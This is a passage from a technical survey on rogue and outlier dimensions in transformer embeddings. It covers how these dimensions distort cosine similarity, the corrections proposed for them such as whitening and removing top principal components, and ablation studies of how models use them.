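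Exact whitening is difficult with real data. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 separate entries to estimate, compared with 768 standard deviations. Errors in the smallest variances do the most harm, because inverting the matrix turns them into the largest weights. Svendsen and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity:

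C_λ = (1 − λ)C + λvI

Here v is the average variance of the coordinates and λ is 0.15. They also add a tiny constant for numerical stability, which the following calculations leave out.

The proof does not hold for the blend. Under the map A, the first part becomes (1 − λ)ACAᵀ, as the cancellation requires. The second part would have to become λvAAᵀ, but it becomes λv′I, where v′ is the new average variance. These are equal if A is a rotation, a reflection or a uniform scaling, but generally not if A stretches some directions more than others, which is the change whitening was meant to remove.

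The loss of invariance from shrinkage depends on the size of the rogue direction, though Svendsen and colleagues describe it as slight and worth the added robustness. In the example, shrinkage turns the variances of 9, 1 and 1 into 8.2, 1.4 and 1.4. The scores for a, b and c become 1.08, −0.35 and −0.02, which are still in the right order. If a second encoder stretches the rogue axis tenfold, exact whitening still gives 4/3, −2/3 and 1/3, but whitening with shrinkage gives 0.39, 0.35 and −0.72, which puts b back above c.

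The problem is smaller in a space with many dimensions, because one large variance raises the average much less. If one of 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance, as in the GPT-2 embeddings that Parupudi measured, and the others share the rest equally, that coordinate still has 1.3 times the variance of each of the others after whitening with shrinkage. If it holds 99%, the ratio is about 19.

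### Deleting the leading directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, correct word embeddings by removing the most variable directions altogether. They subtract the mean, find the principal components u₁, u₂, … in order of decreasing variance, and remove each embedding's part along the first t of them:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (uᵢ · (x − μ)) uᵢ

"All-but-the-Top" recommends removing about one principal component for every hundred coordinates, so seven or eight from a space of 768. The method was developed for static embeddings, where the length of the mean vector was up to half the average length of an embedding, and about ten of 300 directions had much more variance than the rest. The top two components largely reflected how frequent a word was.

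They justify the correction by arguing that good word vectors should favour no direction. For each unit vector q, they compute the sum of exp(q · v) over the vectors v of all words in the vocabulary, then divide the smallest sum by the largest. A ratio of 1 means that no direction stands out. A first-order approximation of the ratio equals 1 only if the mean is zero, and a second-order approximation also requires equal variance in all directions. The correction raised the ratio, estimated from a limited set of directions, from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe and from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec. Strictly meeting the second condition would require whitening, because deletion sets the largest variances to zero and leaves the rest unequal.

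The last step of the published algorithm uses uᵢ · x where the formula above has uᵢ · (x − μ), so it subtracts the mean along each removed direction twice. This leaves a constant offset in every embedding, which is small when the mean is small. But if a top component coincides with a rogue dimension that averages 180, every embedding ends up with −180 in that coordinate, the kind of offset that centering was supposed to remove.

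Unlike standardization, deletion works whichever way the axes point, because the principal components turn with the data. But it is sensitive to unequal rescaling. In the worked example, removing one component deletes the rogue coordinate and gives cosines of 1 for a, −1 for b and 1 for c. Suppose another encoder stores the meaning coordinate at five times the scale. That coordinate's variance is then 25, compared with 9 for the rogue coordinate, so the method deletes the meaning coordinate and keeps the rogue one. The cosines for a, b and c become 1, 1 and −1.

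The table below gives the similarity of x to each anchor under each correction, before and after the 45-degree rotation. Anchors a and c should both rank above b.

| Measure | a, b, c in the original axes | a, b, c after the turn | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.9999, 0.983, 0.975 | the same | in neither |
| Centered cosine | 0.894, 0.447, −0.581 | the same | in neither |
| Standardized cosine | 0.894, −0.447, 0.141 | 0.894, 0.447, −0.581 | only before the turn |
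| Spearman correlation | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | only before the turn |
| Whitened cosine, no shrinkage | 0.894, −0.447, 0.141 | the same | in both |
| All-but-the-top, one component removed | 1, −1, 1 | the same | in both |

### The price of whitening

Whitening works in the example because the low-variance directions carry the meaning. In real embeddings, many low-variance directions may carry only noise, and whitening gives them the same weight as the rest. Suppose 100 of 768 directions hold information and have a standard deviation of 1, while the other 668 hold noise and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Whitening then raises the noise's share of the variance in dot products between unrelated embeddings from 0.07% to 87%.

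The same difficulty arises in canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two datasets that correlate most strongly and in effect whitens both datasets. Kornblith and colleagues note that small changes in the data can alter its results considerably when the largest and smallest variances are far apart. A common remedy is to keep only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance. This is risky with rogue dimensions, because a single direction with 99% of the variance would meet a 99% threshold and all the others would be discarded.

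Whitening also erases the relative size of directions. Kornblith and colleagues argue that these sizes carry information. When they trained the same image network from different random starts, the largest principal components came out similar, and so did the distances between examples, which depend mainly on those components. A measure that ignores size scores two networks that match only in their large components the same as two that match only in their small ones. They conclude that a similarity measure should be invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, but not to every invertible linear map.

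Their argument is less convincing for transformers with rogue dimensions. If the largest direction mainly tracks a token's position or whether it is a full stop, its size is consistent but has little to do with meaning. Centered kernel alignment, the measure Kornblith and colleagues propose, weights each pair of principal components from two networks by the product of their variances. A rogue direction would therefore dominate this measure much as it dominates cosine similarity.

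### When every network looks the same

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps stops working once the width of the embeddings reaches the number of examples. Let X and Y hold the embeddings of the same n inputs in two networks, with one row per input and p columns, and suppose both matrices have rank n. If s is invariant to every invertible linear map of its first argument, then

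s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every Z. The measure gives X and Y the same score against any third set of embeddings, however different the two networks are.

The proof constructs an invertible matrix that turns X into Y. X has n independent rows in a p-dimensional space, so we can add p − n rows to form an invertible square matrix X⁺. Completing Y in the same way gives Y⁺. Let A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. Then X⁺A = Y⁺, and the first n rows give XA = Y. By assumption, replacing X with XA does not change s, so s is also unchanged when Y replaces X.

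For whitened embeddings, the result can be calculated directly. Center the n embeddings and write them as the rows of X. Their covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/n, and the whitened inner products of all pairs form the matrix

XC⁻¹Xᵀ = nX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

If C has no inverse, the pseudoinverse, which inverts it only along the directions in which the data vary, takes its place. Apart from the factor n, the right-hand side is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Centering makes each column add up to zero, and the lists of n numbers that add up to zero form a space of n − 1 dimensions. If X has rank n − 1, its columns span that whole space. Projecting a list onto it just subtracts the list's average, so

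XC⁻¹Xᵀ = n(I − (1/n)11ᵀ)

where 1 is a column of n ones. Nothing on the right depends on the network. Every input has a score of n − 1 with itself and −1 with every other input, so the whitened cosine between any two different inputs is −1/(n − 1). With three points in a plane, for example, whitening turns every triangle into an equilateral one.

With 768 coordinates, this happens whenever the covariance is computed from 769 or fewer embeddings in general position. If the inputs and anchors all belong to that sample, every input that isn't an anchor gets the same anchor list, with −1 in every entry, so a classifier could not tell these inputs apart.

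The effect weakens gradually as the sample grows. When n exceeds p and the centered embeddings vary in all p directions, an input's score with itself accounts for an average of p/n of the sum of squared scores in its row of the matrix. With 768 coordinates, this share is 50% for 1,536 embeddings and 1% for 76,800. Svendsen and colleagues typically estimate the covariance from the full set of embeddings where it is available. The theorem also does not apply to shrinkage, which lacks the exact invariance that the theorem assumes.

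## Measurements on pretrained models

The standard measurement of rogue dimensions comes from Timkey and van Schijndel, who split cosine similarity into its terms in four transformers. Later studies looked for a similar pattern in speech, code, multilingual and larger language models. Some also alter or retrain their models, but the similarity measurements below come from unaltered models.

### Two tests on four transformers

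Timkey and van Schijndel examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with the static embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe for comparison. They ran 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles through the transformers in 128-token sequences. They then drew 500,000 random pairs of the resulting embeddings and calculated each coordinate's share of the average cosine similarity.

In XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.0% of the average cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. The largest share for any one coordinate was 3% in Word2Vec and about 10% in GloVe.

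A constant offset can also produce a large share, even though it barely affects which pairs rank as most similar. The second test therefore removes the coordinates with the largest shares, recomputes every cosine, and correlates the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variance in the old similarities that the new ones explain. An r² near 1 means the similarities still vary across pairs much as they did before, while an r² near 0 means the removed coordinates accounted for most of that variation.

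| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
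| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

Removing one coordinate lowers r² to 0.046 in BERT's layer 11 and 0.028 in XLNet's layer 12. In both layers, the other 767 coordinates explain less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. GPT-2's layer 11 has three coordinates with nearly equal shares, so removing one has little effect, but removing all three has a large effect.

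The two tests can give different results. In GPT-2's layer 2, three coordinates account for 67% of the average cosine, but r² is still 0.899 without them, so they act mostly as an offset there. The depth at which one coordinate starts to dominate also varies between models. RoBERTa's top coordinate already has a 73% share in the static input layer, whereas XLNet's average cosine stays at or below 0.051 through layer 3.

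The published r² values for removing five coordinates are identical to those for removing three in every transformer layer, which looks like a copying error. The values for RoBERTa and for XLNet are also the same in the cosine similarity table as in the Euclidean (straight-line) distance table, so one set is probably a misprint. The main text explicitly gives XLNet's 0.028 as a cosine result.

r² depends heavily on extreme pairs, so a low value doesn't show that the ranking of ordinary pairs changes as much. However, the test selects coordinates by their average contribution, so it could miss one whose contribution averages zero but varies widely.

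Both tests concern only the similarity measure. Deleting a coordinate from two finished embeddings doesn't affect the network, which still computes with all 768 coordinates. The results therefore don't show whether the dominant coordinates carry meaning or affect the model's predictions, which would have to be tested with ablation experiments.

### From a narrow cone to a few axes

Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found anisotropy in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older, non-transformer model ELMo. This anisotropy, in which vectors occupy a narrow cone, appeared to be a property of the whole space. Timkey and van Schijndel argued instead that it lies along a single axis or within a small subspace.

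The embeddings still lie in a cone, because the angles between them are small. The decomposition shows where the cone points. If it pointed diagonally across all 768 axes, each coordinate would contribute about 0.13% of the average cosine. In XLNet, it points almost exactly along one axis, so standardization has a chance of working.

Timkey and van Schijndel report that after they removed five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for GPT-2's static input layer, where the average cosine is 0.484 and the five largest coordinates account for at most 26% of it. Most of the anisotropy in that layer must therefore be spread over many coordinates.

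Ethayarajh found that different occurrences of the same word become less similar to one another in upper layers, and took this as a sign that those layers produce more context-specific embeddings. When Timkey and van Schijndel replicated the measurement, occurrences of the same word in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet were no more similar than random tokens. After they removed five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were consistently more similar than random tokens in every layer of all four models, which showed that the embeddings had kept information about word identity that was not visible in the raw cosine.

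### Speech, code and images

Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, looked for rogue dimensions in XLSR-53, a wav2vec2 speech model that converts each 1/49 of a second of sound into a vector of 1,024 coordinates. Using 1,000 Spanish recordings, they found one coordinate with an unusually large mean in nearly every layer. In layer 12, for example, the largest mean was 90, the second largest 15 and the median 0.9. They describe the gap between the top two means as several orders of magnitude, but no ratio in their table exceeds about 10.

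The average cosine similarity of random pairs in this model was either 0.46 or 0.54. It is unclear which, because the published formula for anisotropy contradicts the explanation that follows it.

Cosine similarity was still useful in this model. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues took 300 spoken examples of 30 words and searched 1,000 recordings for sentences containing the same word, using cosine to compare short slices of sound. On average, 55% of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 17% for a traditional acoustic representation, with each method at its best setting. One of the ten correct answers was always the recording the example came from, which makes the task a little easier. The experiment shows that small differences between high cosines can carry information. It included no search with the rogue dimension corrected, so it doesn't show how much that dimension reduces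 accuracy.

The evidence for code models shows anisotropy but doesn't identify its source. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random programs in three models. Across layers, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B, from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder.

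Diera and colleagues also divided the length of the mean embedding by the average length of an embedding, and got at least 0.85 in every layer. That ratio is close to the square root of the average cosine, so it measures much the same offset. Some of the similarity may be genuine, since every program in the sample solves a competitive-programming problem. They did not break the cosines down by coordinate.

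There is even less evidence for vision transformers. Svendsen and colleagues found tightly clustered anchor similarities in two image transformers, which fits the pattern, but nobody has traced the clustering to particular coordinates in that comparison.

### Larger language models

Coordinates with extreme values are also common in newer and larger language models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo 2. They gave each model 50,000 text fragments, ranked the absolute values of all activations in the layer, and called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median activation fell within the top 1%.

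Every model had outlier dimensions, from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. Most were not outliers in earlier layers. The definition covers dimensions whose values are extreme for most inputs and requires no particular variance, so it is closest to the offset part of the definition of a rogue dimension. Macocco and colleagues did not measure how much these dimensions contribute to cosine similarity.

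They distinguish these outlier dimensions from massive activations, which reach about 1,000 times the average value but occur only at certain positions or on certain tokens, mostly in middle layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that the largest activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on a few types of token. Such a coordinate can have a very large variance without affecting most pairs of tokens.

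These values vary widely in size between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In layers with very large activations, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance, while models without such activations need hundreds. The maximum depends on the sample, since one with few of the affected tokens would miss the largest values.

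*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 21 models from five families on the same sentences in ten languages. It measured the average cosine of random pairs and the number of principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance. The table gives the results for six models, each at the layer where its languages overlap most.

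| Model | Width | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine for different reasons. OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, so its high average comes from an offset that centering would remove. In Qwen3-8B, two directions account for nearly all the variance, and centering would leave them in place. The procedure always counts at least two components, so a single direction might account for most of the variance. These directions need not lie along coordinate axes, and a few tokens with massive activations could produce them.

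Holmström and colleagues also tested which directions contain information about one property, the language of the text. In middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B, a classifier using only the few components with 98% of the variance identified the language no better than chance. A classifier using only the other directions, which have the remaining 2% of the variance, was 96 to 99% accurate.

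### Some similarity scores are more exposed than others

Rogue dimensions can badly distort a model's score on one measure and barely affect its score on another. Holmström and colleagues studied Interlingual Local Overlap, a score from 0 to 1 for how thoroughly a model mixes its languages. The score is based on how many languages appear among each embedding's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

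Centering the embeddings before computing the score from individual tokens changed each model's highest score by at most 0.010, and by 0.003 on average. For scores computed from sentence embeddings, each the average of a sentence's token embeddings, centering changed the highest score by up to 0.127, and by 0.043 on average. The largest changes were in the most anisotropic models, such as Qwen3-14B and SmolLM3.

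A likely reason is that averaging tokens cancels many of the differences between them but leaves their common offset at full size, so the offset becomes larger relative to the differences between sentences. The stability of the token-level score is reassuring about the offset but not about uneven variance.

Two other scores in the comparison use the same sentence embeddings but weight them differently. Centered kernel alignment gives the most weight to directions with large variance. Average neuron-wise correlation compares each coordinate's values across translated sentences and averages over coordinates, so every coordinate has equal weight, much as after standardization.

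Holmström and colleagues correlated both scores with how well models fine-tuned on English performed in other languages, and found correlations of 0.14 for centered kernel alignment and 0.84 for neuron-wise correlation. They attribute the first result to the shared direction of the cone. But their formula centers the data, which removes a common offset, so uneven variance is a more plausible explanation. The 0.84 should also be interpreted cautiously, because it comes from differences between model families and the correlation was not significant within them.

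Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing three coordinates in GPT-2's layer 9 left an r² of 0.490 for cosine and 0.002 for Euclidean distance. But in BERT's final layer, removing one coordinate left an r² of 0.213 for cosine and 0.990 for Euclidean distance.

### Models that largely escape

Static embeddings are the clearest exception to the pattern, but training a transformer to compare sentences can also reduce it. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) compares XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, with a multilingual S-BERT model made by training XLM-R further on sentence similarity and parallel translations. The sentence embeddings are again averages of token embeddings.

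In XLM-R's final layer, random sentences had an average cosine of 0.99, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.89 of it. In the final layer of the S-BERT model derived from XLM-R, the average was 0.27 and no coordinate contributed more than 0.01. Layer 8 changed less. The average fell from 0.92 in XLM-R to 0.35 in the S-BERT model, and coordinate 588's contribution fell from 0.77 to 0.22. Embeddings taken from the middle layers of a sentence model can therefore still have the rogue dimension of the model it was derived from.

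Many sentence encoders use contrastive training, which raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Lowering the similarity of mismatched pairs counteracts a high average cosine. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* cites several studies in which contrastive training spread embeddings more evenly, but its own comparison cannot separate that effect from the benefit of parallel translations.

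The comparison also included multilingual BERT, whose final layer was anisotropic but had no dominant coordinate. The average cosine in that layer was 0.61, and the largest contribution from any coordinate was 0.03. An earlier study found no outlier dimensions in multilingual BERT, but it used a different version of the model, and word embeddings instead of sentence embeddings.

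## Ablations: does the model use the dimensions that dominate similarity?

The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity might also dominate a model's predictions, in which case cosine would at least reflect what the model relies on. Researchers test this by ablation, which means disabling these dimensions and measuring how the model's output changes. The results look contradictory, because ablation has almost no effect in some experiments and ruins the model in others.

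### One dimension in one layer

Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate in one layer to zero and compared the model's predictions before and after. A language model's prediction is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

Here P(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the probability that the ablated model gives to it. The divergence is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and the ablated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Both models still rank "cat" first, so a test of accuracy would not detect the change.

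They repeated the ablation for every coordinate in the last four layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, averaging over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. In GPT-2's final layer, the three coordinates that dominate cosine similarity accounted for a negligible share of the total influence on predictions. The mismatch was just as severe in XLNet, where one coordinate supplies 97% of the final layer's average cosine, but smaller in BERT.

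These shares are divided among 768 coordinates, so the average is only 0.13%, and a share that looks negligible can still be several times the average. Timkey and van Schijndel report that ablating a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than ablating an ordinary one. So rogue dimensions do affect the output, but far less than their effect on cosine similarity would suggest.

The arithmetic of the output step shows how a coordinate with an average of 180 can matter so little. GPT-2 and XLNet give each token t a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final-layer vector c by a vector of output weights for that token:

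logitₜ = Σᵢ cᵢuₜᵢ

Setting coordinate i to zero removes cᵢuₜᵢ from each logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the ablation has no effect if the weight uₜᵢ is the same for every token. For example, a coordinate of 180 with a weight of 0.01 for every token adds 1.8 to every logit and changes no probability. If "the" had that weight and every other token had a weight of zero, the same coordinate would multiply the odds of "the" against any other token by about six. Cosine similarity between two embeddings doesn't involve the output weights. Timkey and van Schijndel did not examine those weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

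### Position and punctuation

Timkey and van Schijndel found the sensitivity to first position and full stops by plotting the values of the most variable coordinate in each layer for 10,000 tokens. They concluded that rogue dimensions handle a small part of a model's linguistic abilities, such as punctuation and position. But the plots show only a correlation, and later work suggests that the first token and the full stop matter for another reason.

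### Two dimensions in every layer

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) got a very different result from a larger intervention in the same year. In *BERT Busters*, they looked for coordinates whose learned scale and shift in layer normalization were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two, coordinates 308 and 381. They set the scale and shift for both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters and fixes the two coordinates at zero in every layer's output.

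BERT's loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. This loss is the average of −ln p over the correct tokens, where p is the probability the model gave them, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 10% to 1%. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling two random coordinates in BERT raised its loss only to 2.31.

Disabling both coordinates also hurt models already fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. BERT's score fell by 44.1 points on judging sentence similarity and by 27.9 on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task. This suggests that the trained network depends on these two coordinates but can largely do without them after further training.

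*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the damage over five fine-tuning runs, with MNLI accuracy falling from 84.5% to 58.4%. The sizes of coordinates 308 and 381 also correlated with how often each token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data, much more strongly than those of random coordinates did. The correlation for coordinate 381 was highest in the middle layers, where disabling it also did the most harm. The correlation for coordinate 308 was highest in the early layers, but disabling it did the most harm near the end.

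The ablation also changed BERT's attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. In the intact model, many attention heads focus on punctuation and special marker tokens, both of which are very frequent. Disabling the two coordinates removed this pattern, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest that its loss may explain the fall in accuracy.

To test whether token frequency causes these dimensions, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. In the first two, disabling the most damaging coordinate lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% and from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they replaced many common tokens with rare ones, and disabling the most damaging coordinate lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8% to 74.4%. The smaller drop supports a causal role for frequency, but replacing tokens at random also corrupts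 the text. They acknowledge that the drop may be smaller because the model is weaker.

### Constants that the network needs

Massive activations are the clearest case of a network needing values that contain almost no information about the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as single values above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 language model, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output for a short text are this large.

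The model's performance depends on these values being large, but not on how they vary between texts. Sun and colleagues changed the values only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages over 100 texts left it at 68.94%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing them raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 4.88 to 5,729 on one corpus, while replacing them with their averages left it at 4.88.

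They describe massive activations as bias terms, meaning constants that the network adds whatever the input. The process has four steps.

1. An early layer produces the huge values at the first token and, in some models, at certain punctuation marks.
2. Normalization divides each token's vector by its overall size. The vectors of these few tokens are then close to zero except in the huge coordinates, so they no longer depend much on the word.
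3. In later layers, the other tokens direct most of their attention to these few tokens.
4. Attention therefore adds nearly the same vector to every token.

On this account, the first token is a convenient place for a constant because every text has one, and a full stop is convenient because it carries little meaning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the first step to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward layer, at a fixed position in each model. Massive activations appear when that coordinate's value passes a threshold. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) leaves the function of these activations open because its experiments cannot distinguish a role in attention from a role as a bias or in regulating training.

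A coordinate can vary greatly across tokens even if its value at one position is nearly constant across texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 across texts. If one token in a hundred has this value and the rest are near 0, the coordinate has a standard deviation of about 254 over all tokens. It would look like a high-variance dimension in a sample of embeddings, although almost all its variance reflects which tokens have the large value.

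### A push towards frequent tokens

Large final-layer coordinates have a more direct role in several newer models. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco and colleagues argue that these coordinates raise the probability of common words. They had the eight models they had measured predict the next token after each text fragment. They then zeroed all the outlier dimensions in the last layer at once, and in a second test zeroed all the other dimensions instead.

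| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
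| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points in the first five models and spread the predictions over more tokens, including rarer ones. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only the outlier dimensions left, the models mostly predicted words and symbols such as "the", "in" and the comma. Some of these predictions were right, since "the" and "a" alone account for 7.5% of the correct answers.

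Something must counteract the outlier dimensions' push toward common tokens such as "the", or the model would always favour them. Macocco and colleagues split each logit into two sums, one over the outlier dimensions and one over all the others. When Pythia-12B predicted a common token, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to that token's logit as the other 5,084 combined.

They then looked at passages where Pythia predicted "States", a token that it chose equally often with and without the outlier dimensions. In these passages, the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", much as they do when "the" is the right word, and only a little to the logit of "States". A lead of 5 would make "the" about 150 times as likely as "States", but the other dimensions favoured "States" by even more. The same pattern held in the other four models. The outlier dimensions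 act like a constant, and the rest of the network adjusts the prediction to the context.

Pythia's saved checkpoints show this specialization developing during training. At step 500 the model had only one outlier dimension but already overpredicted words such as "the" and "and". Many outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them degraded the model's performance more as training went on.

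The other three models don't fit this pattern, so frequent-token dimensions are common but not universal. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions have extreme values but little effect on predictions, because their contributions to the logits nearly cancel out. Removing the outlier dimensions from Stable-12B greatly reduces accuracy but makes the predictions less varied.

The finding also conflicts with Puccetti and colleagues' result that BERT's predictions shifted toward more frequent tokens after the ablation. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in model type and in how each study identified its dimensions. The depth of the ablation may also matter. Zeroing coordinates throughout BERT damages its ability to use context, which could leave it predicting mostly common words.

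### Task information after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a rogue dimension another function. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five binary GLUE tasks. They then classified each input by whether the highest-variance coordinate of its sentence embedding was above or below a threshold, ignoring all the others.

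In GPT-2, this one number did nearly as well as the full model. It reached 91.69% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 91.77% for the full model, and averaged 79.7% over the five tasks, compared with 81.9%. The gap in the average was larger in BERT (69.4% compared with 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% compared with 88.2%).

This experiment shows that one coordinate can be enough, but not that the model needs it. Many other coordinates also worked well on their own, especially those with high variance. On one task, BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension came within 0.6% of the full model. Fine-tuning apparently encodes the answer in many coordinates at once. The results are also weak evidence about models without fine-tuning, whose coordinates haven't been trained to separate the two answers.

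### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which layers were ablated. A final-layer coordinate affects only the output step, whereas an intermediate one passes through the attention and normalization of every later layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two coordinates only in the last layer, the model still worked, but the loss grew as they included earlier layers. This agrees with the small final-layer effects that Timkey and van Schijndel measured.

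Zeroing a large coordinate before a normalization step also changes all the others. Many models divide each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. If one coordinate is 180 and the other 767 have a size of 1, the root mean square is about 6.6, so normalization shrinks the small coordinates to about 0.15. If the large coordinate is set to zero, they stay at about 1, more than six times their usual size. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that this rescaling is the main function of outliers. An intermediate ablation may therefore harm performance even if the next layer doesn't directly use any information in the coordinate.

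The effect also depends on how many dimensions are disabled. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling one dimension throughout GPT-2 large raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised its perplexity more than 300-fold. Testing dimensions one at a time, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, cannot detect those that matter only in combination.

The studies also select dimensions in different ways. Timkey and van Schijndel chose the coordinates that dominate cosine. Puccetti and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if disabling it did at least five times the usual damage, so harm was part of their definition. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two most damaging coordinates in every layer of XLNet, which raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Those two might not include the coordinate that dominates cosine in the final layer, so the result doesn't contradict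 the small effect there.

Similar ablations affect some models much more than others. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing one coordinate from LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion rather than word by word, made it output repetitive loops. Removing the largest coordinate from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy only slightly. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) also cites evidence that suppressing massive activations is harmless in some models.

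### Zero or the mean?

Most of these experiments set a coordinate to zero, which is a large change if its usual value is 180. Zeroing removes both the constant part of the coordinate and its variation across inputs, while replacing it with its mean removes only the variation. A large effect from zeroing therefore doesn't show that the coordinate contains information about the input.

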